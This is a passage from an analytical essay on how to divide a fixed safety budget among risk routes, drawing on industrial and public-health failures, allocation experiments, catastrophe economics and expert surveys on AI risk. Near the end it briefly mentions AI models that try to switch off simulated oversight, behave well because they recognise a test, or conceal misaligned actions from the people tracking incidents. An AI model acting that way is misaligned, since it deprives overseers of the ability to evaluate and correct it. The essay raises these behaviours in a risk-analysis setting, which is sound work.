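These four programmes were chosen because they failed, so they can't show how often neglect leads to disaster. Estimating that would also require examples of programmes that neglected something and came to no harm, which are hard to find because investigators rarely study them.

A safety budget can look bad after an accident even if it was spent as well as possible. Suppose a plant's engineers have spent theirs this way, and there remain one large danger with a 1% chance of causing a disaster and 20 small ones with a 0.1% chance each. The small ones got little attention because removing them would cost more than it is worth. Together they carry about a 2% chance of disaster, so if a disaster happens, the chance is about two in three that it came from one of them. Investigators would then find a neglected route, even though moving money to it beforehand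 would have been a mistake.

Earlier warnings about a route are weak evidence that it was neglected if people had also warned about many other routes. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told the 9/11 Commission that there had been tens of thousands of warnings of terrorist threats, and probably hundreds of thousands. A warning about suicide hijacking would have been hard to pick out among them. The commissioners were aware of this problem and quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark that a signal is always crystal clear after the event.

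The warnings before Three Mile Island were much better evidence. The same sequence of errors had already happened at another plant, and the 1974 study had compared small leaks with large breaks before anyone knew which would cause the next accident. The letter about Pirbright was also specific, since it described the drains that later leaked.

The evidence for polio is better still, because the planners wrote down their conditions before the switch. The shortage of injected vaccine in 2016 broke one of these conditions, regardless of what happened afterwards. Judging the others took some discretion. One was that no persistent type 2 outbreak should remain. The GPEI's *Trigger, Prerequisites, Readiness, & Other Important Considerations* (2024), a draft annex to the evaluation, marks this condition as "not met" because of virus in the Nigerian state of Borno, but in the final report Molodecky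 and Sutter consider it largely met. Opinion of the whole project changed far more than these judgements did. The campaign once published an article titled *Study shows "the switch" was a success*.

### Why concentration worked against smallpox

In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against smallpox, which then infected more than ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign concentrated on one disease and relied on one vaccine. The original plan was to vaccinate nearly everybody, but staff found that they could stop an outbreak by finding each patient quickly and concentrating vaccinations on the people around them.

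This worked because smallpox had only one important route, from person to person. No other animal carried the virus, so it would die out once people stopped infecting each other. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, so health workers could find cases. One dose of vaccine gave years of protection. The vaccine contained a related virus that couldn't turn into smallpox, so vaccinating more people didn't start new outbreaks.

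Type 2 polio differs on the last three points. Only about one infection in 2,000 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before anyone notices. Children need several doses of oral vaccine, and the vaccine can restart the disease.

Smallpox is also a case chosen because it succeeded. The WHO's campaign against malaria in the 1950s and 1960s was concentrated too, relying mainly on spraying houses with DDT. Mosquitoes became resistant, and in 1969 the WHO gave up its goal of worldwide eradication. Concentrating on one method can be a good strategy, but it is risky unless that method can block every important route.

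Even the smallpox campaign had to cover every country, because one country with smallpox could infect the others. It concentrated on one method and moved its staff to wherever the disease remained. Its success made laboratory escapes a more important route of infection, because fewer people were immune as vaccination ended. In 1978, virus from a laboratory in Birmingham killed a woman. Governments responded by destroying or moving their stocks of the virus until only two laboratories kept any.

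Someone who thinks that nearly all the risk from AI comes from misalignment, and that one technique could remove it, could reasonably cite the eradication of smallpox as a reason to concentrate on that technique. The example offers little support for this approach if they also expect serious misuse, because the technique would have to prevent that too.

### Weakest links and displaced risks

We can sort the failures by asking whether better work on the neglected route would have been enough to prevent the disaster, and whether work on the guarded route had made the neglected one more dangerous.

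| Case | Would work on the neglected route have been enough? | Had earlier safety work made that route worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes, if operators had known to leave the cooling on | Possibly, through the design of control rooms |
| Pirbright | Yes, if somebody had repaired the drains | No sign of it |
| September 2001 | Only if several layers had improved | Somewhat, since tests for explosives had replaced some hand searches |
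| Germanwings 9525 | Perhaps, if a doctor had reported the co-pilot's illness | Yes, the door kept the captain out |
| Polio switch | Probably, if health workers had ended the early outbreaks | Yes, fewer children were immune |

Pirbright is the clearest example of a weakest link. The virus left through the drains, and no improvement to the laboratories' doors or air filters would have stopped it. Three Mile Island is nearly as clear an example, although the President's Commission suspected that concentrating on large breaks had led designers to ignore what operators would need in a slow accident. In both cases, it would have been right to move some money to the neglected route.

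Neither case supports the strict weakest-link rule, under which work on the better-guarded routes is worth nothing. Large pipe breaks were still possible in 1979, and the virus could still have escaped from Pirbright through the air, so the safeguards against both were worth having, as the product rule implies.

Polio comes closer to the strict weakest-link rule if each country is treated as a link. One strain that emerged in Nigeria in 2020 caused more than 760 cases in 15 countries. But a well-prepared country could largely protect itself, like the islander who builds a wall down the middle of Anarchia. In Egypt, for example, where more than 95% of children received their routine vaccines, type 2 virus circulated for about two years without paralysing anyone.

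With both the cockpit doors and the polio switch, the safety measure itself increased another risk, a danger that moving money doesn't remove. Better alignment may do the same if it makes AI more useful to criminals. Planners need to ask what a measure will weaken, and to keep a way of undoing it. Molodecky and Sutter suggest withdrawing the remaining oral polio vaccines region by region, starting where the risk is lowest. That would limit the damage from a mistake, but the early stages wouldn't be a very good test, because the Americas and most of Europe stayed free of vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks after 2016 even while the switch was failing in Nigeria and the Congo.

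## How should a fixed budget be divided, and how well do people divide it?

A funder has to divide the money before knowing which route will fail. If the funder knows each route's survival probability and how much a given sum would raise it, there is one best way to divide the money under the product rule. Elga and colleagues proved what it is, then gave the problem to about 2,000 people. On average, they divided the money too evenly and gave too little to the most dangerous routes. Another team found almost the opposite, that people care too much about the worst part.

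### Where the next pound should go

Let s be a route's current survival probability, and let a be the amount the whole budget would add to it. Returns are linear, so a route that receives a fraction v of the budget has a survival probability of s + a × v. The funder wants to maximize the product of these probabilities across all routes.

Raising one route's survival probability by 10% of its present value also raises overall survival by 10%. Money therefore does the most good where it buys the largest percentage increase, which is where s/a is lowest. Elga and colleagues call s/a the "complacency" of a route. It is the number of budgets needed to double the route's survival probability.

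If three routes have s = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and a = 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, their ratios s/a are 1, 1.5 and 8. The first money goes to route 1, which has the lowest ratio. Spending a fraction v of the budget on a route raises its ratio by v, because (s + av)/a = s/a + v. Once route 1 has received half the budget, its ratio is 1.5, the same as route 2's. The funder should then split the rest equally between these two routes, which raises both ratios to 1.75. Route 1 gets 0.75 of the budget, route 2 gets 0.25, and route 3 gets nothing.

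In general, if k routes receive money, the share of route i is

vᵢ = 1/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the route's ratio and c̄ is the average ratio of the k routes. To find k, the funder lists the routes from the lowest ratio up and includes as many as possible while the last one still gets a positive share. With two routes, the shares are ½ + (1.25 − 1) = 0.75 and ½ + (1.25 − 1.5) = 0.25. With three, the last share would be negative.

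| Division of the budget | Survival probabilities afterwards | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 0.20, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.048 |
| All on route 3 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.054 |
| A third on each | 0.27, 0.37, 0.83 | 0.081 |
| All on route 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.096 |
| 0.75, 0.25 and 0 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.80 | 0.098 |

Putting everything on route 1 is nearly as good as the best division, while the even split loses a third of the possible gain. A funder with half this budget or less should put everything on route 1, because that amount isn't enough to raise route 1's ratio above route 2's. Even a much richer funder should spend nothing on route 3 until routes 1 and 2 are perfectly safe, because their ratios would still be only 5 at a survival probability of 1.

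The best division doesn't always give the most money to the most dangerous route. If spending the whole budget on route 2 could add 0.4 instead of 0.2, the best division would be 0.375 of the budget for route 1 and 0.625 for route 2, which would bring them to 0.275 and 0.55. Route 1 is more dangerous, but it would get the smaller share because progress there costs twice as much.

This result depends on the risks being independent. In the second example, the weakest-link rule gives route 1 about 0.83 of the budget and route 2 about 0.17, which brings both routes to 0.37. If the catastrophes tend to happen together, the best division probably lies between that one and the one for independent risks. In the first example, both rules give the same division because a point costs the same on routes 1 and 2.

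When every risk is small, the rule comes down to buying the cheapest reduction in risk.

### Dividing $100 million

In experiments by Elga and colleagues, participants imagined running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, with $100 million to divide among projects against three independent disasters. Their aim was to minimise the chance that any of the three happened. The researchers told them how likely each disaster was and what the full budget would achieve against it. In an example that Elga posted online, the probabilities were 98%, 91% and 57%, so the chance of avoiding all three was below 0.1%.

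The researchers wrote 120 of these tasks, with best answers spread over the whole range of possible divisions. They recruited about 3,600 Americans and analysed the answers of the 2,072 who passed a check question. Each participant did six tasks.

Three groups read different descriptions of the projects. The first read how much the money would reduce the chance of each disaster, and the second read how much it would raise the chance of avoiding each one. The third also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster, so they didn't have to work out s/a. For the three routes above, the factors would be 2, 1.67 and 1.125.

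In the first version, people spread the money too evenly. On a scale from 0 (everything on one project) to 1.10 (an even three-way split), the best divisions averaged 0.83 and the participants' divisions averaged 1.03. Elga and colleagues describe this as a pattern in mean allocations, and taking means may exaggerate how evenly people divided the money. If half the participants put everything on one project and the other half put everything on another, the mean would be an even split between the two, even though no participant split the money.

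Averaging can't explain the other error. The researchers sorted the routes into six bands by survival probability and found that participants had given too little to the lowest band and too much to the next four.

To measure the error, Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model in which a project's share falls with s (survival) and rises with a (the effect of money), both measured relative to the other projects. The weights that best matched the participants' divisions were 0.97 for survival and 2.39 for the effect of money, while those that best matched the optimal divisions were 3.63 and 2.98. So people gave the effect of money about 80% of its optimal weight, but survival only about 27%.

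For the three routes in the worked example, the fitted model predicts that people would divide the budget roughly 43%, 40% and 17%. This division isn't optimal, but it would still achieve about four-fifths of the possible gain, with overall survival at 0.089.

Showing people the multiplying factor didn't help. In that group 59% failed the check question, compared with about a third in the other groups, and those who passed still did no better. Elga and colleagues report no significant difference between the three versions, but their t-tests couldn't have found one, because the three shares in each task add up to 100% and the mean share is therefore always a third. However, mean allocations correlated with the best divisions at 0.74 in the first version and 0.52 in each of the others, which suggests that the new descriptions made people slightly worse.

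The participants' choices might look better if returns diminished. Elga and colleagues told them that the last million dollars would do as much as the first, but concede that this is unrealistic in most cases. If four times the money bought only twice the improvement, so that each route ended at s + a√v, the best division for the three routes would be about 58%, 39% and 3%. The predicted split of 43%, 40% and 17% would achieve about 95% of the possible gain, and an even split 87%. The habit of spreading money may therefore be sensible in ordinary life and a mistake mainly in the laboratory. Returns that rise with scale would make spreading money a bigger mistake.

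### Overvaluing the weaker link

*The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports nine experiments with 3,653 people. Most of the experiments involved prizes that depended on meeting two independent requirements. If one requirement has a 20% chance of being met and the other has a 40% chance, the chance of winning is 8%. Raising the first to 35% or the second to 70% would increase the chance of winning to 14%. Overall, people preferred the 15-point increase to the weaker requirement, although the researchers had expected them to be drawn to the larger, 30-point increase.

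In the first experiment, participants could improve one link by typing "ab" over and over. They accepted 59% of the offers to improve the weaker link and 49% of the equally valuable offers to improve the stronger one. In the second, the offers to improve the stronger link were one to four points larger, which made them the better deal, but participants were still five to nine percentage points less likely to accept them. When the researchers asked another group which link they would rather see reduced, 59% chose the stronger one.

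The largest effect was among managers. They imagined that their company had to finish the sensors and the navigation software for a self-driving car. They read that one team was "pretty unlikely" to meet the deadline and that the other's chances were like a coin flip. Of the 67 managers in the final sample, 87% chose to help the team less likely to meet the deadline, although helping the other team would have been just as good.

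Lewis and colleagues think people judge an improvement mainly by how much it reduces the biggest obstacle. In *Why Managers May Forgo Small Wins*, an article from Tuck, the business school where he teaches, Feiler says a one-point increase is indeed worth more on the weaker link, but that people "use that logic like a sledgehammer".

The effect depends on who is in the sample. Participants who rushed or misunderstood the instructions often leaned the other way, towards the larger number of points. The researchers excluded many of them. In the second experiment, they aimed to recruit 600 people and kept 248. Without these exclusions, the bias is still statistically significant in seven of the nine experiments, but not in the second.

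### Can both findings be right?

Elga and colleagues found that people gave too little money to the worst route, while Lewis and colleagues found that people were too keen to improve it. The findings differ partly because the two teams asked for different decisions. Elga and colleagues let participants choose the amounts, while Lewis and colleagues offered ready-made improvements, so participants could not split a sum between them. A preference for balance could cause both errors, because someone who likes equal sums will underfund the worst route, while someone who likes equal probabilities will be too keen to improve it.

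Lewis and colleagues can't rule out that people prefer balanced probabilities, but one of their results doesn't fit that explanation. When people chose which link to improve, 64% chose the weaker. When the researchers presented the same options as two complete lotteries, for example 28% and 40% against 20% and 56%, people split evenly. If they preferred balance, they should have favored the more balanced lottery too.

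The range of probabilities probably matters more. In Lewis's first experiment, the weaker link had a 10–30% chance of success and the stronger 40–60%. With a wider range, the preference for the weaker link shrank as the gap between the two improvements grew. If that trend continued in a straight line, the preference would vanish when the stronger link was roughly six or seven times as likely to succeed as the weaker. Elga's tasks included survival probabilities as low as 1%, and in the example posted online, the safest route was more than 20 times as likely to go well as the most dangerous one. Perhaps people overrate repairs to a fairly weak link and underrate repairs to a very weak one, because going from 2% to 4% looks trivial even though it doubles the chance of survival.

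This would fit the finding that the shortfall in Elga's experiments was in the lowest band, but it is a guess, since neither team gave the same people both kinds of task. The wording is a less likely explanation. Lewis and colleagues spoke of success, while Elga and colleagues spoke of disaster in their first experiment. But the shortfall persisted when Elga and colleagues spoke of avoiding disaster instead.

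A third experiment is closer to Elga's result. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing all their winnings and having to stop. A small payment halved the risk for that round, and each further payment halved it again. A 10% risk therefore needs two more payments than a 2.5% risk to reach the same level. People paid too much to reduce the small risks and too little to reduce the large ones, and they went "extinct" more often than they would have with the best strategy. They faced only one risk at a time, so a wish to spread money across projects can't explain the misallocation. They seem to have adjusted too little to the size of the risk.

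Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should compare whole budgets, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, instead of judging projects one by one. The lottery result from Lewis and colleagues gives this some support, since the bias towards the weaker link disappeared when people compared complete packages. When people instead saw the overall chance of success beside each separate improvement, they still favoured the weaker link by about five percentage points. However, the two lotteries were equally good, so the even split between them doesn't show whether people could have picked out a better one.

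A foundation's board could easily try this by looking at four or five complete budgets with an estimate of S beside each. The board may need the help less than the participants did. Nearly all the participants were members of the public, playing for small bonuses or with imaginary money, and Elga and colleagues want someone to repeat the study with policymakers. Professional grant-makers can calculate s/a in a spreadsheet, but nobody tells them s and a. However, Lewis's study of managers found that experience of running projects doesn't protect people from the bias.

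### Should society pay to avert every catastrophe?

The budget has been fixed so far, but a government also has to decide how much to spend. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that paying for every project on a list can be a mistake even when each project's benefit exceeds its cost.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless averted, and each will halve consumption, the goods and services people live on. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Welfare in each period is −1/C, where C is consumption, so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer.

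| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People facing two catastrophes would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert one while the other is still to come. Averting either one costs 35%, so each project is worthwhile when considered alone. But once they have averted one, they would give up only a third of what remains to avert the other, which is less than the 35% it would still cost. It is therefore best to avert exactly one.

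Martin and Pindyck sum up their general result as "benefits add but costs multiply". For each project, let K be the proportional loss of welfare from paying its cost, and B the loss from paying the most that society would be willing to pay. The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

If society is going to avert the first catastrophe anyway, it should avert a second only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁, not just greater than 1 as in the usual test.

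They say the hurdle is higher because the first payment leaves people poorer, so a second payment hurts more. That is true, but being poorer also makes the second catastrophe hurt more. The two effects cancel, so the first project's cost doesn't appear in the hurdle. The hurdle rises with the first project's benefit, because people who have averted one catastrophe expect a better future and have less reason to make sacrifices to protect it.

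Starting with the best single project and working down the list can also be a mistake. Suppose the first of three projects costs a third of consumption and is worth up to half, while the other two each cost a fifth and are worth up to three-eighths. The first project alone scores 1.33 on the formula, more than either of the others alone. All three together score 1.37, but the second and third without the first score 1.41, so the project that looks best by itself shouldn't be in the set. Elga's rule avoids this problem because a funder can divide money as finely as they like, whereas these projects are all or nothing.

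Martin and Pindyck also apply their formula to seven dangers: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With the welfare function above, society should avert all of them except climate change and earthquakes. If people mind more about being poor, it should avert climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, even though each of those three passes the usual test. Martin and Pindyck stress that the inputs are rough, so what is on the lists matters less than how easily they change.

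Martin and Pindyck's model gives no reason to leave an AI route unguarded if the aim is survival alone, because in it people live through each catastrophe and carry on with less. A second catastrophe makes averting the first more valuable in their model, raising what people would pay from 33% of consumption to 40%. Under the product rule, a second danger makes averting the first less valuable. Efforts to prevent different catastrophes are therefore complements when any of the catastrophes would end everything, and substitutes when people survive them poorer. The substitution also depends on how much more a loss hurts people who are already poor. With a logarithmic welfare function, which is less steep than −1/C, the interaction disappears and the usual test works.

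Even with deaths added, the model doesn't cover extinction. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, consider pandemics that kill part of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They value the lost lives using studies of how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, and conclude that averting major pandemics is worth more than 10% of consumption. But they point out that people would pay far more to avoid certain death than those studies imply. The model also can't treat extinction as a fall in consumption to zero, because −1/C would then fall to minus infinity and any price would be worth paying to prevent it.

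An AI catastrophe might leave nearly everyone alive but poorer, as a wave of AI-assisted attacks on power grids could, or it might kill everyone, as an engineered pandemic or a takeover by misaligned systems could. When other dangers are under control, someone worried mainly about the first kind of catastrophe has some reason to do less about a remaining danger, while someone worried about the second kind has a reason to do more.

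The cost side of Martin and Pindyck's argument hardly matters for a foundation, because a foundation's grants are far too small to change world consumption. It could matter to governments considering a long halt to AI development, if the halt meant giving up a noticeable share of future income while they were also paying for expensive programmes against pandemics and climate change.

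## What should be funded when nobody knows which route is the bottleneck?

In the experiments on dividing $100 million, the researchers told participants how likely each disaster was. A real funder has to rely on experts, who disagree widely about which AI route is most dangerous.

### How experts divide the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts compared 24 risks from AI. They answered anonymously in three rounds between September and November 2025, and between rounds they could read each other's reasons and change their answers. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures against it. The average estimates were 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the concentration of power, and about 17%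 each for misaligned AI and for racing between developers.

If these averages were the true risks, it would hardly matter which route was the bottleneck. The probability of surviving would be 79% for misuse and 83% for misalignment, so under the product rule, raising the first by one percentage point would be worth only 5% more than raising the second by one point. But averages can hide a lot of disagreement, as they can in the budget experiments. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts diverged sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were. They disagreed more about risks without a track record, such as misalignment and the concentration of power, than about risks like cybercrime. When all the experts chose their three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if they had chosen at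 random.

The percentages also cover events much milder than extinction, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. They are already a little old, since the experts answered months before the attack on Hugging Face, which Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports alongside the percentages.

An older survey found even more disagreement. In August 2020, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% of the probability among five scenarios and "other". Among the 75 who replied, the median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. But 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one person. Their median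 confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. "Other" had the highest median, at 20%, so some of the danger may lie on a route that isn't on a funder's list.

Larger surveys of AI researchers are less useful for this purpose. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in one, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". The wording matters too. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, more than 4,000 researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and their answers suggest that existential threat is not their main worry.

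None of these surveys shows how much good a given sum would do on each route, which a funder needs to know, along with the risk, to use the s/a rule. Saeri and colleagues asked experts what would happen if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The average risk estimate fell from 17% to 7% for racing, from 17% to 9% for misalignment and from 18% to 11% for the concentration of power. But the experts may each have imagined different efforts, and nobody estimated what those efforts would cost, so the larger fall for racing doesn't show that it is the easiest of the three to fix.

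### What is it worth to find out?

Suppose the probability of surviving one of two routes, misalignment and misuse, is 0.2 and the probability of surviving the other is 0.8, with each equally likely to be the lower one. The funder has enough budget to add a total of 0.2 to these probabilities, split between them in any way.

Under the weakest-link rule, putting the whole budget on one route raises overall survival to 0.4 if that route is the bottleneck and leaves it at 0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. Splitting the money evenly gives 0.3 for certain. A funder who knew which route was the bottleneck could reach 0.4 with the full budget or 0.3 with half of it, so finding out is worth up to half the budget.

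Under the product rule, putting the whole budget into one route gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 if that route is the weaker one and 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 if it is the stronger one, an average of 0.26. Splitting the budget evenly gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. A funder who knew which route was weaker could get 0.32 with the whole budget, or could match the even split by adding 0.1375 to the weaker route, which takes about 69% of the budget. It is therefore worth spending up to about 31% of the budget to find out which route is weaker.

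The even split does slightly better than the bet because improvements on the two routes are complements. If the weak route gains x and the strong one gains y, overall survival is

(0.2 + x)(0.8 + y) = 0.16 + 0.8x + 0.2y + xy

With even odds, the first three terms average 0.26 however the funder divides the money. Only the last term depends on the division, and it is largest when x and y are equal. But this gives a small funder little reason to split. If the budget added only 0.02 in total, splitting it equally would raise overall survival by just 0.0001 more than spending it all on one route.

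Diminishing returns are a much better reason to split the budget. Suppose that spending a fraction v of the original budget on a route adds 0.2√v, so that half the budget adds 0.14 instead of 0.1. Splitting now gives 0.34 under the weakest-link rule and 0.32 under the product rule, while betting on one route still gives 0.30 and 0.26. Finding out which route is the bottleneck is still worth up to half the budget under the weakest-link rule, because an even split always sends half the money to the wrong route. Under the product rule, finding out is worth only about 16% of the budget, because money spent on the stronger route also does some good.

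Real studies are sometimes wrong. Again assuming constant returns, the table shows the largest share of the budget worth spending on a study, depending on how often such studies identify the right route.

| Chance that the study is right | Weakest-link rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 3% |
| 70% | 29% | 11% |
| 90% | 44% | 26% |
| 100% | 50% | 31% |

These limits have to cover the delay a study causes as well as its fees. If waiting a year for the results makes the remaining money buy a tenth less safety, the delay does about as much harm as losing a tenth of that money. A study is also worth less to a funder who already has a good idea of the answer. Under the weakest-link rule, a funder who is 90% sure which route is weak should pay at most a tenth of the budget for certainty.

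### Regret and broad measures

Planners who don't want to put odds on the possibilities can use a rule based on *regret*, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. They work out the largest regret each option could lead to and choose the option for which it is smallest. In the example, a bet on one route has a largest regret of 0.2 under the weakest-link rule and 0.12 under the product rule. The figures for an even split are 0.1 and 0.05, so planners using the regret rule would split.

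It gives the same split whatever the odds, which is a serious weakness. If misuse were 90% likely to be the weak route, spending everything on preventing misuse would average 0.38 under the weakest-link rule, compared with 0.30 for the split.

The regret rule can also be swayed by options that nobody would choose. Imagine a reckless project that takes the whole budget, raises survival on misuse by 0.3 and lowers it on misalignment by 0.15. Under the weakest-link rule, overall survival is then 0.5 if misuse is the weak route and 0.05 if misalignment is. The regret rule rejects the project, but the possibility of reaching 0.5 increases the regret from neglecting misuse, so the rule now gives misuse three-quarters of the money instead of half. It's hard to see why a rejected proposal should move a quarter of the budget. When the odds are very uncertain, regret seems more useful for checking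 a plan than for making one.

Another response is to fund measures that help on every route, such as slowing development, as discussed earlier, so it matters less which route is weak. In the example, a broad measure is better than an even split if it adds more than 0.1 to each route, which is half of what the whole budget could add to a single route. A broad measure may also help on a route that nobody has listed, whereas splitting the money between the known routes probably won't.

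A measure that looks broad may still harm one of the routes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises a concern similar to Casper's, that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier.

The next table compares the responses, again with constant returns. Each cell shows the average result followed by the worst.

| Response | Weakest-link rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on one route | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.20 |
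| Split evenly (also the least regret) | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.27, 0.27 |
| Spend a fifth on a study that is always right, then fund the weak route | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.29, 0.29 |
| Spend a fifth on a study that is right 70% of the time, then fund the route it names | 0.31, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.19 |
| Fund a measure that adds 0.12 to each route | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.29, 0.29 |

Under the product rule, paying for the mediocre study is slightly worse than betting without one. Paying for diagnosis first makes sense only if the diagnosis is cheap or accurate, so it matters a lot whether anyone can reliably find a bottleneck.

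### How economists look for a binding constraint

Development economists have tried to find the bottleneck in poor countries with slow growth. Advisers used to give governments long lists of desirable reforms. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argue that governments can't do everything at once and should concentrate on the "most binding" constraint, the one whose removal would do most for growth. That constraint needn't be the largest distortion in the economy. A very high tax on foreign borrowing, for instance, does little harm in a country where nobody wants to invest.

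A reform can also make other problems worse, as alignment techniques might. Hausmann and colleagues think economists can rarely predict these side effects. They therefore recommend the reforms with the largest direct benefits, which side effects are less likely to cancel out.

To find the constraint, an analyst works down a decision tree, starting with why people invest so little. Finance may be too expensive, investments may earn too little, or investors may expect to lose their earnings to taxes or corruption. Each answer leads to narrower questions, and prices often provide the best evidence.

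Brazil and El Salvador show why prices matter. Both had low savings and poorly educated workers, and both grew slowly despite major reforms. In Brazil, people were willing to pay a great deal for more savings. In 1998 its foreign debt was 4.6 times its exports, and its overnight interest rate was over 30% after inflation. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in Latin America, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, investment didn't rise. More schooling was also worth much more to a worker in Brazil than in El Salvador. Hausmann and colleagues conclude that Brazil lacked savings, while El Salvador lacked profitable things to invest in after the decline of cotton and coffee. They reached their conclusion about El Salvador largely by ruling out the alternatives, so it depends on their having listed them all.

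The same shortage was therefore a bottleneck in only one of the two countries. A better business climate might even have harmed Brazil, because more people would have competed for the same scarce savings and pushed interest rates up further.

The bottleneck can also move. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for about a decade after modest reforms, thanks to tourism, export factories and money from workers abroad. Its weak institutions didn't hold back growth at first, partly because closed resorts could provide their own security. The institutions mattered more as the economy grew, and a banking crisis ended the boom in 2002.

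*Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) lists four signs that a constraint is binding, taken from a paper by Hausmann and co-authors. People would pay a lot to relax the constraint, growth changes when the constraint does, people try to get around it, and the businesses that depend least on the constrained input do best. An analyst combines these signs with a prior estimate of how common the problem is, much as a doctor does with symptoms.

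The method has had plenty of criticism. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, says it seldom produces priorities in practice because almost every problem is a major constraint in some context. *Panama's growth diagnostics* (2007) reports that applying it thoroughly requires more data than Panama had, although the method still produced a careful and organised discussion. Felipe and Usui, in *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach*, warn against applying it indiscriminately. According to Lippolis, they object that it always assumes more investment is the key to growth, when a country may instead need to use its investment better. In such a country, the analyst would start with the wrong question, and every later answer would be of little use.

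Lippolis also describes an objection by Francisco Rodriguez, who asks why a government should remove one constraint completely instead of halving two. In their own reports on individual countries, Hausmann and his co-authors often recommend working on several constraints. The economist Avinash Dixit suggested replacing the tree with a table of possible causes, their likelihoods and their effects. Hausmann and his co-authors conceded that this would be better in theory, but kept the tree because it is easier to understand.

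### Diagnosing the AI routes

Prices are the best evidence in growth diagnostics, but a slightly lower risk of AI takeover has no market price. Some of the other signs still apply to AI risk. If attackers move to another company's model whenever one company tightens its filters, the filters were getting in their way, and the second company's model has become the weak point. But a lack of demand for a safeguard proves little. Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf criticised growth diagnostics for being unable to handle cases where both supply and demand are missing, and AI safety may have many of these. For example, if nobody has invented a reliable test for hidden goals and no developer would use one anyway, we won't see anyone trying to buy one.

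Evaluations give more direct evidence. Testers can check whether a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, or whether it tries to switch off simulated oversight. But a dangerous ability is only one condition for a catastrophe. The pathogen test doesn't show how many people would try to misuse the model or how many would get past its filters. In the oversight test, a model with hidden goals may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

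Forecasts can connect test results to risks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that risk would change if language models reached certain abilities and if people adopted certain safeguards. The experts expected the risk to rise substantially if models passed some of the tests. Questions like these resemble Dixit's table and address both how dangerous a route is and how much a safeguard would help. Similar questions would be worth asking about misalignment and the concentration of power, though forecasters would have less evidence to use.

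Track records would help a funder decide which forecasters to believe, but no one will build a track record on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers smaller harms, such as losses from cybercrime, as well as catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population. The questions about smaller harms will be answered first. Someone who forecasts those accurately deserves more trust about cybercrime, and perhaps a little more about AI takeover.

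Incident reports can be strong evidence of which route is weak. Suppose serious incidents are four times as common on the weak route as on the strong one. If the first incident is a case of misuse, the chance that misuse is the weak route rises from 50% to 80%. That is as informative as a study that is right 80% of the time, and the funder doesn't have to pay for it. But if people notice only a quarter of misalignment incidents, because the systems involved conceal what they did, the chance rises only to about 65%. A funder who counts reports without adjusting for this would be too confident that misuse is the weak route.

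In this example, the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't help identify the weaker route. One route has a survival probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8, so several quiet years are equally likely whichever is weaker. Identifying it takes evidence about a particular route, which mostly appears when that route is under strain. Criminals try to misuse AI all the time, and developers learn from their attempts. But nobody can observe how well a government resists an AI-assisted coup until someone attempts one. The first serious attempt might succeed, and then the evidence would come too late.

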